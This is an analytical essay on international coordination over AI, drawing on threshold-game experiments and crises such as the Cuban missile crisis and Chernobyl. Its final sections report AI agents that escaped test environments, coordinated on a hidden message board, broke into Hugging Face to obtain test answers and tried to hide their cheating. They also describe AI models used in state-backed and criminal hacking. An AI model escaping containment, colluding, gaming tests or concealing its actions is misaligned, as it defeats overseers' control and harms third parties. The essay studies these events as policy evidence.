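Cooperation collapsed where the theory predicted, between uncertainty ranges of 10 and 20 chips. With the narrower range, even the six groups that weren't certain to avoid the loss had at least a 30% chance of doing so. So a modest increase in uncertainty can by itself cause a sudden loss of cooperation. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that the second study probably reused those groups, in which case only the three rows between them are new evidence.

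### Later experiments

These students played only once, whereas governments negotiate repeatedly. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) therefore used a ten-round game, played by 40 groups of six people in Australia. Each person started with $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a shared account each round. If a group missed its threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining money.

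Groups had on average a 90% chance of avoiding the loss when the threshold was known to be $120, and a 42% chance when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. An earlier study of the same design, by Dannenberg and colleagues, found chances of 100% and about 42%.

Uncertainty did less damage here than in the one-round games, partly because contributions fell by only about 15%, from $119 to $101, instead of by half. The range of possible thresholds also started at zero, so a contribution of $101 still gave a 42% chance of success. In the German game, a group that gave fewer than 100 chips had no chance.

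Some groups received a surprise warning halfway through. Being told that the threshold was between $84 and $156 didn't help, and those groups' average chance of safety was 38%. A narrower range of $108 to $132 significantly raised later contributions. The average chance rose to 61%, although Hurlstone and colleagues had too few groups to rule out luck for that rise. Only two of the ten groups given the narrower range reached $132, the amount that guaranteed safety. Most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, when another $2 per person would have guaranteed it.

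An uncertain threshold still seems to produce more cooperation than no threshold, as another Barrett and Dannenberg experiment found. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some studies find groups do worse when players don't even know the odds, while others find no significant effect. Nobody can give governments reliable odds on AI either.

### From students to AI powers

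AI has fewer major players than the German game, which should make cooperation easier. If two players shared the losses and returns that ten players shared in that game, each would lose €75 if they missed the threshold and earn €0.25 per chip. The widest range that still allowed stable cooperation would grow from 15.8 chips to 75/0.75, or 100, which covers everything from 100 to 200. The United States and China also have less reason to free-ride than a small country does, because each has so much at stake. This advantage shrinks if cheaper training brings in more players.

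The players are also unequal. A country that is behind may see a halt as a way to keep it behind. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and others that began with three rounds in which poor players had to give the maximum and rich players gave nothing. The rich then kept giving much less than the poor. But when players could make pledges, the rich offered to make up the difference, and groups were much more likely to avoid the loss. So inequality may be manageable if the stronger side makes a credible offer.

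Private gains from developing AI are a more serious obstacle. A student who withholds a chip saves at most €1, while a country that keeps developing AI may gain profits and military power, partly at its rival's expense. If the expensive chips cost €3 instead of €1, the widest workable range for ten players would shrink from 15.8 chips to about five.

A hidden threshold could also provoke an attack. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a forum post, argues that people will probably recognise only in hindsight the point at which AI gave one state a decisive advantage. A rival that feared permanent subordination might therefore strike before it was sure the threshold was near. The laboratory games did not include this risk, because no student could gain by stopping another from playing.

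Governments may also disagree about whether there is any threshold. In the experiments, everyone knew that one existed. Suppose that in the game with a known threshold of 150, one player believes there is only a 30% chance that the threshold is real. Giving nothing saves that player €5.25, after subtracting the lost returns, and the expected loss is only €4.50, so the player will free-ride even though everyone agrees where the threshold would be. Anyone in this game who puts the chance below 35% would do the same, and a single defector can make the whole group fail.

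The loss at an AI point of no return is also less direct than the money a student loses by missing the threshold. A government that misses the coordination window loses the option to impose limits later. A government that doesn't expect to want limits will not give up much to keep that option.

### What better measurement could change

Barnett argues that people may recognise AI thresholds only after passing them. Nobody knows how far chips can spread before inspection fails, and nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do.

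The spread of chips is easier to measure, because governments can count them. To track capabilities, Barnett recommends that companies report any incidents and what their models can do, and that governments protect whistleblowers. Stronger options include outside audits, staff interviews, and permanent inspectors modelled on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. These measures could reveal a dangerous model before its developer released it, and show governments how close their rivals are to building one.

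Testing AI models would not reveal exactly where the danger begins. Benchmarks often miss important capabilities, and Barnett considers it hard to translate their results into a level of risk. Evaluators also can't test a model directly until it exists, so if the threshold is the training of the first dangerous model, testing that model comes too late to prevent crossing it. Tests of smaller or unfinished models could give earlier warning, but only if capabilities grow predictably.

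Measurement might also have to be very precise to change what governments do. In the German game, every group failed when the threshold could lie up to 10% either side of the middle value. In the Australian game, that much uncertainty allowed some improvement, but 30% either side did not. The precision needed for AI would depend on the stakes, but current estimates are far less precise than any of these. Ho's 80% range is that the compute needed for training falls by a factor of 2 to 50 each year, which implies that it could take anywhere from 3 to 17 years before one chip can do work that now takes 100,000.

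Governments could instead agree on their own limit, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, which is exact even if the danger beyond it is uncertain. But crossing a negotiated limit does not automatically cause a catastrophe, so the limit deters nobody unless governments enforce it.

Barrett and Dannenberg suggest designing treaties so that countries lose by staying out. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that don't take part. MARPOL, a treaty on pollution from ships, sets technical standards for oil tankers, and these standards become more valuable to each country as others adopt them. Members of an AI agreement could similarly refuse to sell advanced chips to non-members. Few factories make those chips, so many states would have a reason to join wherever the threshold was, as long as they expected the main suppliers to join. The threat would be much weaker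 against a country that could make its own chips.

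## Whether crises reopen windows: the Cuban missile crisis and other cases

Governments that have missed a chance to coordinate might get another after a bad enough scare. The usual precedent is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war and preceded several arms agreements.

*The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein, 2025) recounts how President John F. Kennedy revealed on television on 22 October that the Soviet Union had secretly begun installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He announced a naval blockade, with military action to follow if it failed. Over the next few days, work on the missile bases sped up, a Soviet crew shot down an American reconnaissance plane, and more than 100,000 American troops assembled in Florida. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy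 pledged not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

### The case that Cuba reopened a window

On 20 June 1963, eight months after Kennedy's speech, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. On 5 August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, followed in 1968. The SALT I agreements of 1972 limited missile defences and long-range missiles. The Option Space, a newsletter that covers AI and geopolitics, describes the two agreements of 1963 as "scaffolding" for the two later ones.

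The leaders connected the crisis with arms control. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December 1962 that, with Cuba settled, they could solve "a far simpler question", nuclear tests. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that he was encouraged. Kahan and Long (1972), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, argue that the crisis gave both men a clearer sense of how dangerous a confrontation could be, which led to "rapid progress" on the test ban.

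The hotline is the best example. According to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*, both governments had proposed faster links between their leaders before the crisis, the United States in April 1962 and the Soviet Union in July. But each had put the idea into a draft treaty on general disarmament, and the Soviet Union would not separate it from the rest of the treaty. That December, the United States suggested that governments could adopt such measures one at a time, and six months later the two governments agreed to set up the hotline. Without the crisis, the idea might have stayed in those drafts for years.

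### Four years of talks before the crisis

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the test ban's longer history through declassified American documents. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret tests. They designed a network of 170 monitoring posts, which they expected to detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions as small as five kilotons. Negotiations opened that October, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they talked.

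The main dispute was over underground tests, which can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. The United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, and the Soviet Union wanted a veto over their visits. New American data then suggested that the Geneva scientists had been too optimistic about telling tests from earthquakes. The US Air Force had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but its work was so secret that the error went unnoticed for several years.

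A ban on all tests except underground ones would avoid the dispute. The United States proposed this in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and the Soviet Union refused each time. The treaty they signed in August 1963 was essentially the same proposal, so the idea and the technical work behind it came before the crisis.

### Two crises that had the opposite effect

Two other crises in the same negotiations made agreement harder. By the spring of 1960, the negotiators had settled almost everything except how many inspections to allow and how long to suspend small underground tests. They hoped their leaders would decide both at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Soviet territory, and the prospect of agreement disappeared.

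The following year the two sides confronted each other over the status of West Berlin. During that crisis, in September 1961, Khrushchev ended the pause in testing. The United States resumed its own tests two weeks later, and the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

The Berlin crisis may have been as dangerous as the Cuban one. Wenger and Suri (2000), in *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente*, call Berlin the most dangerous confrontation of the Cold War and quote Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official at the time, who agreed. Yet Berlin produced no arms control, which suggests that fear of war is not enough to produce it.

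The difference may be due to how the crises ended. After Cuba, each leader had a settlement he could defend at home, and neither wanted to reopen the argument over Berlin. In April 1963 Khrushchev told an American envoy that the city was no longer a source of trouble. In September 1961 nothing had been settled, and a government that stopped testing might have seemed to be giving in. But with only three crises to compare, many other explanations would fit equally well.

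### What changed in 1963

After the Cuban crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev first tried for a complete ban on nuclear tests, including underground ones. Khrushchev, whose government had refused any inspections a year earlier, offered two or three a year. The Americans had cut their demand from between 12 and 20 to between eight and ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The two sides were perhaps two inspections a year apart, but they did not agree on a complete ban.

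They disagreed about more than detection. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A US government history in the LBJ Presidential Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025) attributes the lack of a complete ban in 1963 to the failure to agree on verification.

Khrushchev also kept rejecting the partial ban until late spring, about seven months after the crisis. According to Burr and Montford, secret messages between the leaders and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June "broke the ice". Talks began in Moscow on 15 July, and the three governments signed the treaty 21 days later.

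This treaty needed no inspectors, because each side could use its own instruments to detect tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The crisis may have made the governments more willing to agree, but only on what they could already check from outside. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, the Chatham House paper, argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights, an objection much like Khrushchev's. An agreement made quickly after an AI crisis might therefore cover large data centres, which satellites can see, and leave out whatever only an inspector could find.

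Wenger and Suri give several other reasons for the thaw of 1963. The Soviet Union feared that West Germany would get nuclear weapons, and the United States feared that China would. Each hoped a test ban would hold back the country it feared. Khrushchev's quarrel with China was also growing worse, and the American negotiator in Moscow thought Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly to isolate Beijing. The tests of 1962 had taught the Americans little that could change the military balance, so they had less to lose by giving up such tests.

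Some of these reasons predate the crisis. In August 1962, the US secretary of state told the Soviet ambassador that both countries would be better off if no others developed nuclear weapons. But the crisis may have strengthened these reasons. In Wenger and Suri's account, it made West Germany, France and China more determined to follow their own military policies, which gave Washington and Moscow more reason to act together.

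The crisis therefore probably hastened the test ban rather than caused it. The earlier date may still have mattered a great deal. Kennedy died in November 1963, and Khrushchev lost power in October 1964, the same month China exploded its first nuclear bomb. If the talks had taken two years longer, other leaders would have had to finish them, and the treaty could no longer have kept China from getting the bomb.

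### The arms race after the crisis

The treaty ended most of the fallout from testing but did little to slow the arms race. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom the Nuclear Museum quotes, credits it with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, because underground tests are much more expensive. But the three original signatories could afford them, and Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made underground testing routine. France and China never signed, and China carried out 22 more tests in the atmosphere by 1980.

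In 1963 the US and Soviet governments wanted a complete test ban but could not agree on how to verify it. Underground testing continued for three more decades, and diplomats did not complete a comprehensive treaty until 1996, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. By then instruments could detect almost any test above one kiloton, which removed much of the technical objection. But by the late 1990s the political will had gone, and the US Senate refused to approve the treaty.

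Meanwhile the arsenals grew. Katzenstein puts the American stockpile at about 20,000 warheads in 1960 and 31,000 in 1967, and the combined American and Soviet total at about 70,000 in the 1980s.

Kahan and Long argue that the crisis contributed to this growth. Soviet leaders believed they had been forced to retreat because they had fewer nuclear weapons, and they resolved never to be so weak again. The Soviet force of intercontinental missiles grew from about 200 in late 1964 to 340 in 1966 and 730 in 1967. The United States responded by ordering missiles with several warheads each. An American analysis from early 1963, now in the National Security Archive, had already found signs that the Kremlin had decided to spend much more on strategic weapons.

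The Soviet build-up had other causes besides the crisis. Kahan and Long themselves think Khrushchev sent the missiles to Cuba mainly because the Soviet Union was already far behind, so the motive for a build-up predated October 1962. An American estimate from about a year after the crisis, since published by the State Department, identified 18 Soviet intercontinental missile complexes and found that work on all of them had begun before December 1961. Khrushchev also resisted the most expensive plans, and the largest expansion began under his successors in 1965. The crisis probably strengthened an existing Soviet ambition and discredited Khrushchev, who had tried to achieve it cheaply.

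This makes it harder to credit the crisis with SALT I. The Soviet Union refused to negotiate limits on its missiles until it had caught up, and talks began only in November 1969. Kahan and Long judged that many of the best opportunities had gone by then. The agreements of 1972 strictly limited missile defences but let each side keep all the long-range missiles it had already built or begun to build, and they did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on a missile. Someone who thinks the crisis helped could reply that no Soviet government would have accepted permanent inferiority, so the build-up was a necessary step toward any agreement. Even if that is right, the two sides agreed to limits only ten years after the crisis, when they had far more weapons.

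SALT I did not end the competition either. The Soviet Union kept modernising its missiles during the 1970s. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, identifies that programme and the sense of vulnerability it caused in the United States as a major reason relations became so dangerous again.

The link to the Non-Proliferation Treaty is more plausible. St. Louis Public Radio (2013) reports the common view that the test ban helped prepare the way for it. But by 1968 China had also become a nuclear power, which gave Washington and Moscow a new reason to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Nobody can say how much the crisis six years earlier contributed to the treaty.

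### Kingdon's policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon explained why the same proposal can fail for years and then succeed within weeks. In Kingdon's account, major change becomes possible when three things coincide:

- a problem that people can no longer ignore
- a worked-out solution that looks affordable
- favourable politics, such as a shift in public mood or a new leader

The short period in which all three coincide is a policy window. It closes as attention moves elsewhere, so someone has to connect the problem with the solution in time. Kingdon called people who do this policy entrepreneurs.

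This account fits the test ban well. The partial ban had been ready since 1959, but there was not enough urgency to adopt it until the crisis in October 1962 made the danger impossible to ignore. Khrushchev still would not accept the ban for the first seven months afterwards, and the politics were not favourable until the following June.

Kingdon's theory grew out of American domestic politics, where one government decides. An AI agreement needs favourable politics in Washington and Beijing at the same time. If each government were receptive 20% of the time, independently of the other, both would be receptive only 4% of the time. A crisis that frightens both at once is therefore much more useful than two separate crises that each frighten one.

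The same three elements help to compare other shocks.

| Event | Problem it exposed | Solution at hand | Politics | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 1957 | Soviet lead in rockets | More research and more missiles | Americans wanted to catch up | Faster arms race |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Weak American safety rules | Domestic reform | Other countries saw an American problem | No treaty |
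| Ozone hole, 1985 | Damage to a shared atmosphere | Draft controls and substitute chemicals | American government and industry in favour | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | No duty to warn neighbours | An agency that could draft treaties | European pressure, a more open Soviet government | Two conventions in five months |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Poor preparation everywhere | A health agency, but no agreed treaty | National interests, US–China hostility | Weak agreement, 2025 |

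### Two reactor accidents

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. The United States reformed its nuclear regulator, and power companies set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. Other countries sent observers and reviewed their own rules, but none pressed for a treaty. The Option Space argues that this was because the accident revealed a kind of failure the United States could correct by itself.

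Chernobyl was different because the radiation crossed borders. The reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and two days later workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident only after Sweden pressed it to. Within five months, governments had agreed on two conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and the other on helping those affected.

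The Option Space attributes this speed largely to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency already had experts whom both sides of the Cold War trusted and staff who could draft treaties, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Creating such a body from scratch could have taken years. Three Mile Island had helped too, because it led to the American institute on which nuclear operators modelled the worldwide association they founded after Chernobyl.

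The two conventions required fairly little, however. A government that signed them promised to report accidents and help with the consequences, but it could go on building reactors of any design. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a duty to report dangerous incidents to other governments. Chernobyl is much weaker evidence that a crisis could produce a ban on large training runs, because the leading countries would have to give up something they want.

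The 2011 Fukushima accident led only to a nonbinding action plan, even though it received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl and the IAEA was still able to respond. Perhaps the cross-border harm was too small, or the 1986 conventions had already filled the most obvious gap.

### The ozone hole and COVID-19

Governments agreed on a treaty to protect the ozone layer soon after a shock, but the conditions for it had developed over years. Scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. Two chemists had identified the danger in 1974, but the chemical industry successfully opposed regulation for about ten years. By the time the hole appeared, the UN's environment programme had prepared a framework for negotiations, and DuPont, a leading manufacturer, had found profitable substitutes for the harmful chemicals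 and changed sides. US Secretary of State George Shultz persuaded a government that generally disliked regulation to support a strong treaty. The treaty has since removed 98% of the harmful substances, relative to 1990.

COVID-19 was a far larger shock and produced much less. The World Health Organization already existed, and two earlier outbreaks had exposed weaknesses in the international response. After SARS in 2003, governments strengthened the existing rules on reporting diseases. After Ebola in 2014, experts called for better coordination, but no binding agreement followed. Governments decided to negotiate a pandemic treaty only in December 2021, almost two years into the pandemic, and took more than three years to finish it. The agreement has no direct means of enforcement, leaves important questions about sharing pathogens unresolved, and does not include the United States.

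One reason was that the United States and China argued over whether the pandemic virus had come from an animal or a laboratory, whereas investigators could trace the fallout of 1986 to one Soviet reactor. Rich countries also bought most of the early vaccines for themselves. Countries disagreed about who was responsible and who should pay, even though they all saw the pandemic as a disaster.

The 2008 financial crisis falls in between. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* credits it with stronger capital rules for banks and a new international body to monitor financial risk. That body replaced a weaker one, and regulators and central banks already had the powers and expertise to act. But the richest economies wrote most of the new rules, and poorer countries that had also suffered from the crisis had little say. Countries without advanced AI companies could have as little say after an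 AI crisis.

### Sputnik

A policy window can lead to competition rather than restraint. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans already knew that Soviet rockets were improving, but a satellite overhead alarmed them far more than earlier reports had. Within a year, Congress put large sums into science and education. All of Kingdon's elements were present, and the available solution was to compete harder.

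Sputnik helped cause the Cuban crisis. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* recounts that the United States placed medium-range missiles in Europe, including 15 in Turkey, to reassure its allies after Sputnik. Americans also came to believe in a "missile gap" favouring the Soviet Union. After taking office in 1961, Kennedy tripled the rate at which the United States built missile submarines and doubled its capacity to produce land-based missiles. Kahan and Long note that he continued this programme even after better intelligence showed that the gap did not exist. By then the Soviet Union was so far behind that putting missiles in Cuba looked like a cheap way to catch up.

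But Sputnik also helped the test ban. The shock led President Eisenhower to give scientists a larger role in the White House. In March 1958, a panel led by one of them, the physicist Hans Bethe, concluded that it was technically feasible to verify a ban with monitoring stations, inspections and overflights. This helped persuade Eisenhower to negotiate. Sputnik thus sped up the arms race but also strengthened the advisers who wanted to limit it. Their work took six years to produce a treaty.

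### Five conditions for an agreement

From Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, The Option Space draws five conditions that make an agreement more likely after a shock:

- an existing institution with the expertise and standing to bring governments together
- clear evidence of what caused the harm
- harm that crosses borders
- political incentives that favour cooperation
- a solution that governments can adopt quickly

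Chernobyl and the ozone hole met all five reasonably well. Three Mile Island lacked cross-border harm, and COVID-19 lacked an agreed cause and favourable politics. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* draws a similar list from a partly different set of crises. Both lists include aligned incentives and existing channels for a response, but the paper adds that decision-makers need legitimate authority and that the public has to see the event as a shared crisis rather than an isolated failure.

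The Cuban missile crisis suggests that one condition should be looser. The crisis caused no nuclear harm in any country, yet the American and Soviet governments both treated it as a warning. A clear threat of shared harm may be enough, at least when the leaders who must agree have felt that threat themselves.

The evidence for these conditions is thin, and The Option Space calls them "a rough map", not a predictive model. Five conditions that can each be present or absent give 32 combinations, so four cases are too few to show which conditions matter. The newsletter chose the cases partly because they were well documented and came up often in discussions of AI. Shocks that changed nothing are less likely to be famous, so this choice may make crises seem more likely to bring change than they are. The cases also leave out treaties that governments negotiated without a disaster, such as those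 on Antarctica and outer space.

The political condition is also close to circular. If governments reach an agreement, an observer can always conclude that their incentives favoured it. The condition is useful as a forecast only if it can be judged before the outcome is known. In early 1963, after Khrushchev had again rejected the partial ban, a careful observer might well have concluded that the condition was not met.

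The conditions also don't determine whether governments will cooperate or race. If a rival's AI system caused the harm, clear attribution could help the two governments write a joint rule, or it could convince one of them to race ahead. Everyone knew the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik in 1957, and the United States responded by speeding up its own space program.

AI currently meets few of the conditions. No international body for AI has the IAEA's combination of technical knowledge and power to convene governments, and investigators might struggle to tell whether a model, its operator or an attacker had caused an accident. Scher and colleagues propose solutions in their draft agreement. Governments can improve some of these conditions in advance, but they cannot choose what kind of crisis they will face.

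### Missiles can go home

A settlement could undo more in the Cuban crisis than it could in many possible AI crises. American planes had photographed the missile sites, so both sides knew which weapons had to be removed. On 27 October, Kennedy asked for them to be made inoperable under UN arrangements, according to correspondence published by the State Department. Soviet ships then carried the missiles home. Cuba could not make more, and that particular danger was over within weeks.

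Nobody can withdraw published model weights the way the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and aerial photographs cannot reveal where the copies are. Even if two governments were as frightened as Kennedy and Khrushchev and trusted each other completely, they could not undo the release.

Nuclear weapons also depend on information, and governments could not keep the basic principles of bomb design secret. But they have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either requires large, expensive plants. Advanced chips could play the same role for AI. If a dangerous model needed 10,000 chips to do serious harm, governments could control access to the chips rather than try to contain the model's weights. This would not work well for a model that runs on only eight chips.

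Whether the precedent applies therefore depends on what has already happened when the crisis comes. If an AI system causes an accident that frightens both governments while its developer still holds the only copies of the weights, the governments could order it switched off and then agree to limit training runs, which need large sites that each side can look for. That would be much like 1963. If the crisis instead begins because someone has published the weights, it is too late to contain that model.

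Epidemics are a closer comparison to AI than missiles are, because a virus, like AI, can copy itself. In 2003, countries contained SARS within four months. COVID-19 frightened governments far more, and they went much further to stop it, closing borders, schools and businesses. But the virus had spread too widely and too easily for them to eliminate it.

A crisis could raise political will and still leave governments worse off. In the earlier example, governments had a 90% chance of being able to enforce limits on AI and a 10% chance of wanting to, which gave a 9% chance of both. If an accident raised the second figure to 80% without affecting the first, the chance of both would rise to 72%. But if the event were the release of a dangerous model, and it cut the chance that governments could contain that model to 5%, the chance of both would fall to 4%, even with the second figure at 80%.

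## AI warning shots and the test of 2026

A warning shot is an event short of global catastrophe that makes a larger future danger clear to people who could act on it. Some people who want limits on AI expect such an event to persuade governments that arguments have failed to move. Others think it will come too late, or that officials will misread it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into another company's systems, which gave both sides a real case to argue about.

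### The dispute over warning shots

People who expect a warning shot to work can point to Chernobyl, after which governments agreed on two conventions within five months. They can also argue that developers improve their models in steps, so small accidents should come before large ones. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, report that some AI security experts thought it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to make policymakers act. Three Mile Island is a less hopeful precedent than Chernobyl, because it changed American rules but led to no treaty.

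The best-known argument on the other side is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, starts from a 1968 experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. Students who each sat with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time, because they judged the danger partly by how calm the others seemed. A fire alarm prevents this, since everybody hears it at once and nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky argues that advanced AI will have no such alarm, so people will go on waiting for each other to react.

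The essay is about recognising how close advanced AI is, not about accidents. But if Yudkowsky is right, an accident would prompt officials to act only if they could see other officials taking it seriously.

The writer Gwern Branwen instead expects normalised deviance, in which people get used to warning signs. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used that idea to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the rocket's seals on earlier flights, but NASA gradually accepted it because those shuttles returned safely. People could likewise grow more tolerant of AI accidents after each one that does no lasting harm. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, also cautions against relying on a warning shot, since people who don't already understand the danger may not recognise one.

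### Eight criteria

Some researchers who want a halt to frontier AI judge possible warning shots by eight criteria:

- likely: the event could plausibly happen
- timely: it happens while governments can still respond effectively
- visceral: people feel it and don't just read about it
- sudden: it happens quickly enough to be a shared moment
- unexpected: it surprises the people who need to change their minds
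- attributed: people believe that AI caused it
- backlash: it turns people against further AI development
- response available: advocates have a workable policy ready

An event can easily fail to meet one of these criteria. If each had an 80% chance of being met, independently of the others, an event would meet all eight only 17% of the time. Across five such events, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one met them all. But if people got used to accidents, so that each event was half as likely to meet them all as the one before, that chance would fall to about 29%. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how many accidents happen before the chance to coordinate ends, and on whether each one makes people more or less alert to the next.

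By the same criteria, a deadlier event might not be a more effective warning shot. A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would be visceral and sudden, but investigators might never find out that AI was involved. They still don't agree on where COVID-19 came from. Doctors would probably also use AI to look for treatments, so the public might end up wanting more AI.

Attacks on infrastructure have a different weakness as warning shots, because the obvious response to an AI-driven one would be to buy better AI defences, not to limit AI. Such an attack would be hard to ignore if it were on the scale of the one in 2021 on the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline. Criminals carried out that attack without AI agents, and drivers across the southeastern United States ran short of fuel. People noticed it far more than a 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours.

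### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the breach back to May. Some of the company's agents were training in environments that were supposed to keep them apart and off the internet. They began leaving notes for each other in a shared software service and found a way through it to the internet. In July, agents stuck on a test of hacking skill used similar methods to look for answers elsewhere. They broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might host the solutions.

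Chris Painter, METR's president, later described the scale to senators, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents for the test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. Painter said the agents also spent days trying to hide that they had cheated.

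The agents had a narrow aim. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they believed the grading software would also check how they had got it. It didn't, so they gained nothing by breaking in. Some agents read the message board and refused to take part.

The breach is therefore good evidence that agents can get past technical controls and cooperate without permission, but much weaker evidence about the products people use, because OpenAI had left out many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. In a later test, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

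OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents before they breached Hugging Face. One team noticed the agents' message board and forbidden internet access in late May. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff traced the activity to the agents but decided the test could go on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents caused an outage. The security team rebuilt the affected service, which happened to wipe the message board, and the tests resumed. The agents rebuilt the board on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face within days.

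The decision of 27 June looks a lot like normalised deviance. The later decision looks more like poor communication, since OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the board. In either case, OpenAI saw the kind of dangerous behaviour it tests for and carried on. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible.

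### Why earlier incidents drew less response

*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay published a few weeks after the breach, said that very little about the breach was new. In November 2025, Anthropic had reported that a Chinese state hacking group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of the work in several successful operations. The report made front pages, and Congress held a hearing, but the hearing also covered quantum and cloud computing, and by the new year most people had moved on.

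A far more damaging attack took place between December 2025 and February 2026, when an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and electoral authorities, and stole hundreds of millions of records. AI did about 75% of the work. In a related attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Claude identified the industrial control systems as a target, though the attackers had shown no earlier interest in them. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

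In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages without instructions to do so. On 1 July, the security firm Sysdig described what it believed was the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish.

The essay attributes the difference in response largely to how the incidents were presented. OpenAI announced the July breach prominently and said it mattered. Anthropic had disclosed the Mythos escape deep in a 244-page document, and the details of the Mexican attacks came from little-known security firms. The July story was also easy to tell, because an AI escaping from a laboratory is a familiar plot.

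Presentation can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic publicised GTG-1002 and attention to it faded too. Who is to blame probably matters as much. Human attackers chose the targets in the GTG-1002 and Mexican cases, so officials could treat both as crime or espionage with a better tool, but nobody at OpenAI had told its models to attack Hugging Face. The table gives a rough judgement of how well the July breach and the Mexican attacks met the eight criteria.

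| Criterion | Hugging Face breach | Mexican government breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Happened | Happened |
| Timely | Probably | Probably |
| Visceral | For AI companies, but hardly for the public | For some victims |
| Sudden | Yes | No, spread over three months |
| Unexpected | For most officials | Less so after GTG-1002 |
| Attributed to AI | Clearly | Partly, since a person directed the attack |
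| Backlash | Mixed | Little |
| Response available | Partly | Mostly ordinary cybersecurity |

The July breach was timely in that OpenAI held the main model privately, so it could deactivate the model and encrypt its weights. That option won't last for models of similar ability. If open models trail closed ones in hacking ability by six or seven months, an open model could match the July models in early 2027.

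The incident did worst on the visceral criterion. Nobody died, and no service that the public depends on stopped working. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, but he runs the company that caused it. This may explain why people inside AI companies reacted first and most strongly.

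### "Pacing the Frontier"

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and responded by pausing reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release and moving staff to security and alignment. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It also told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the flagged activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These are the clearest effects of the breach, though OpenAI can reverse all of them at will.

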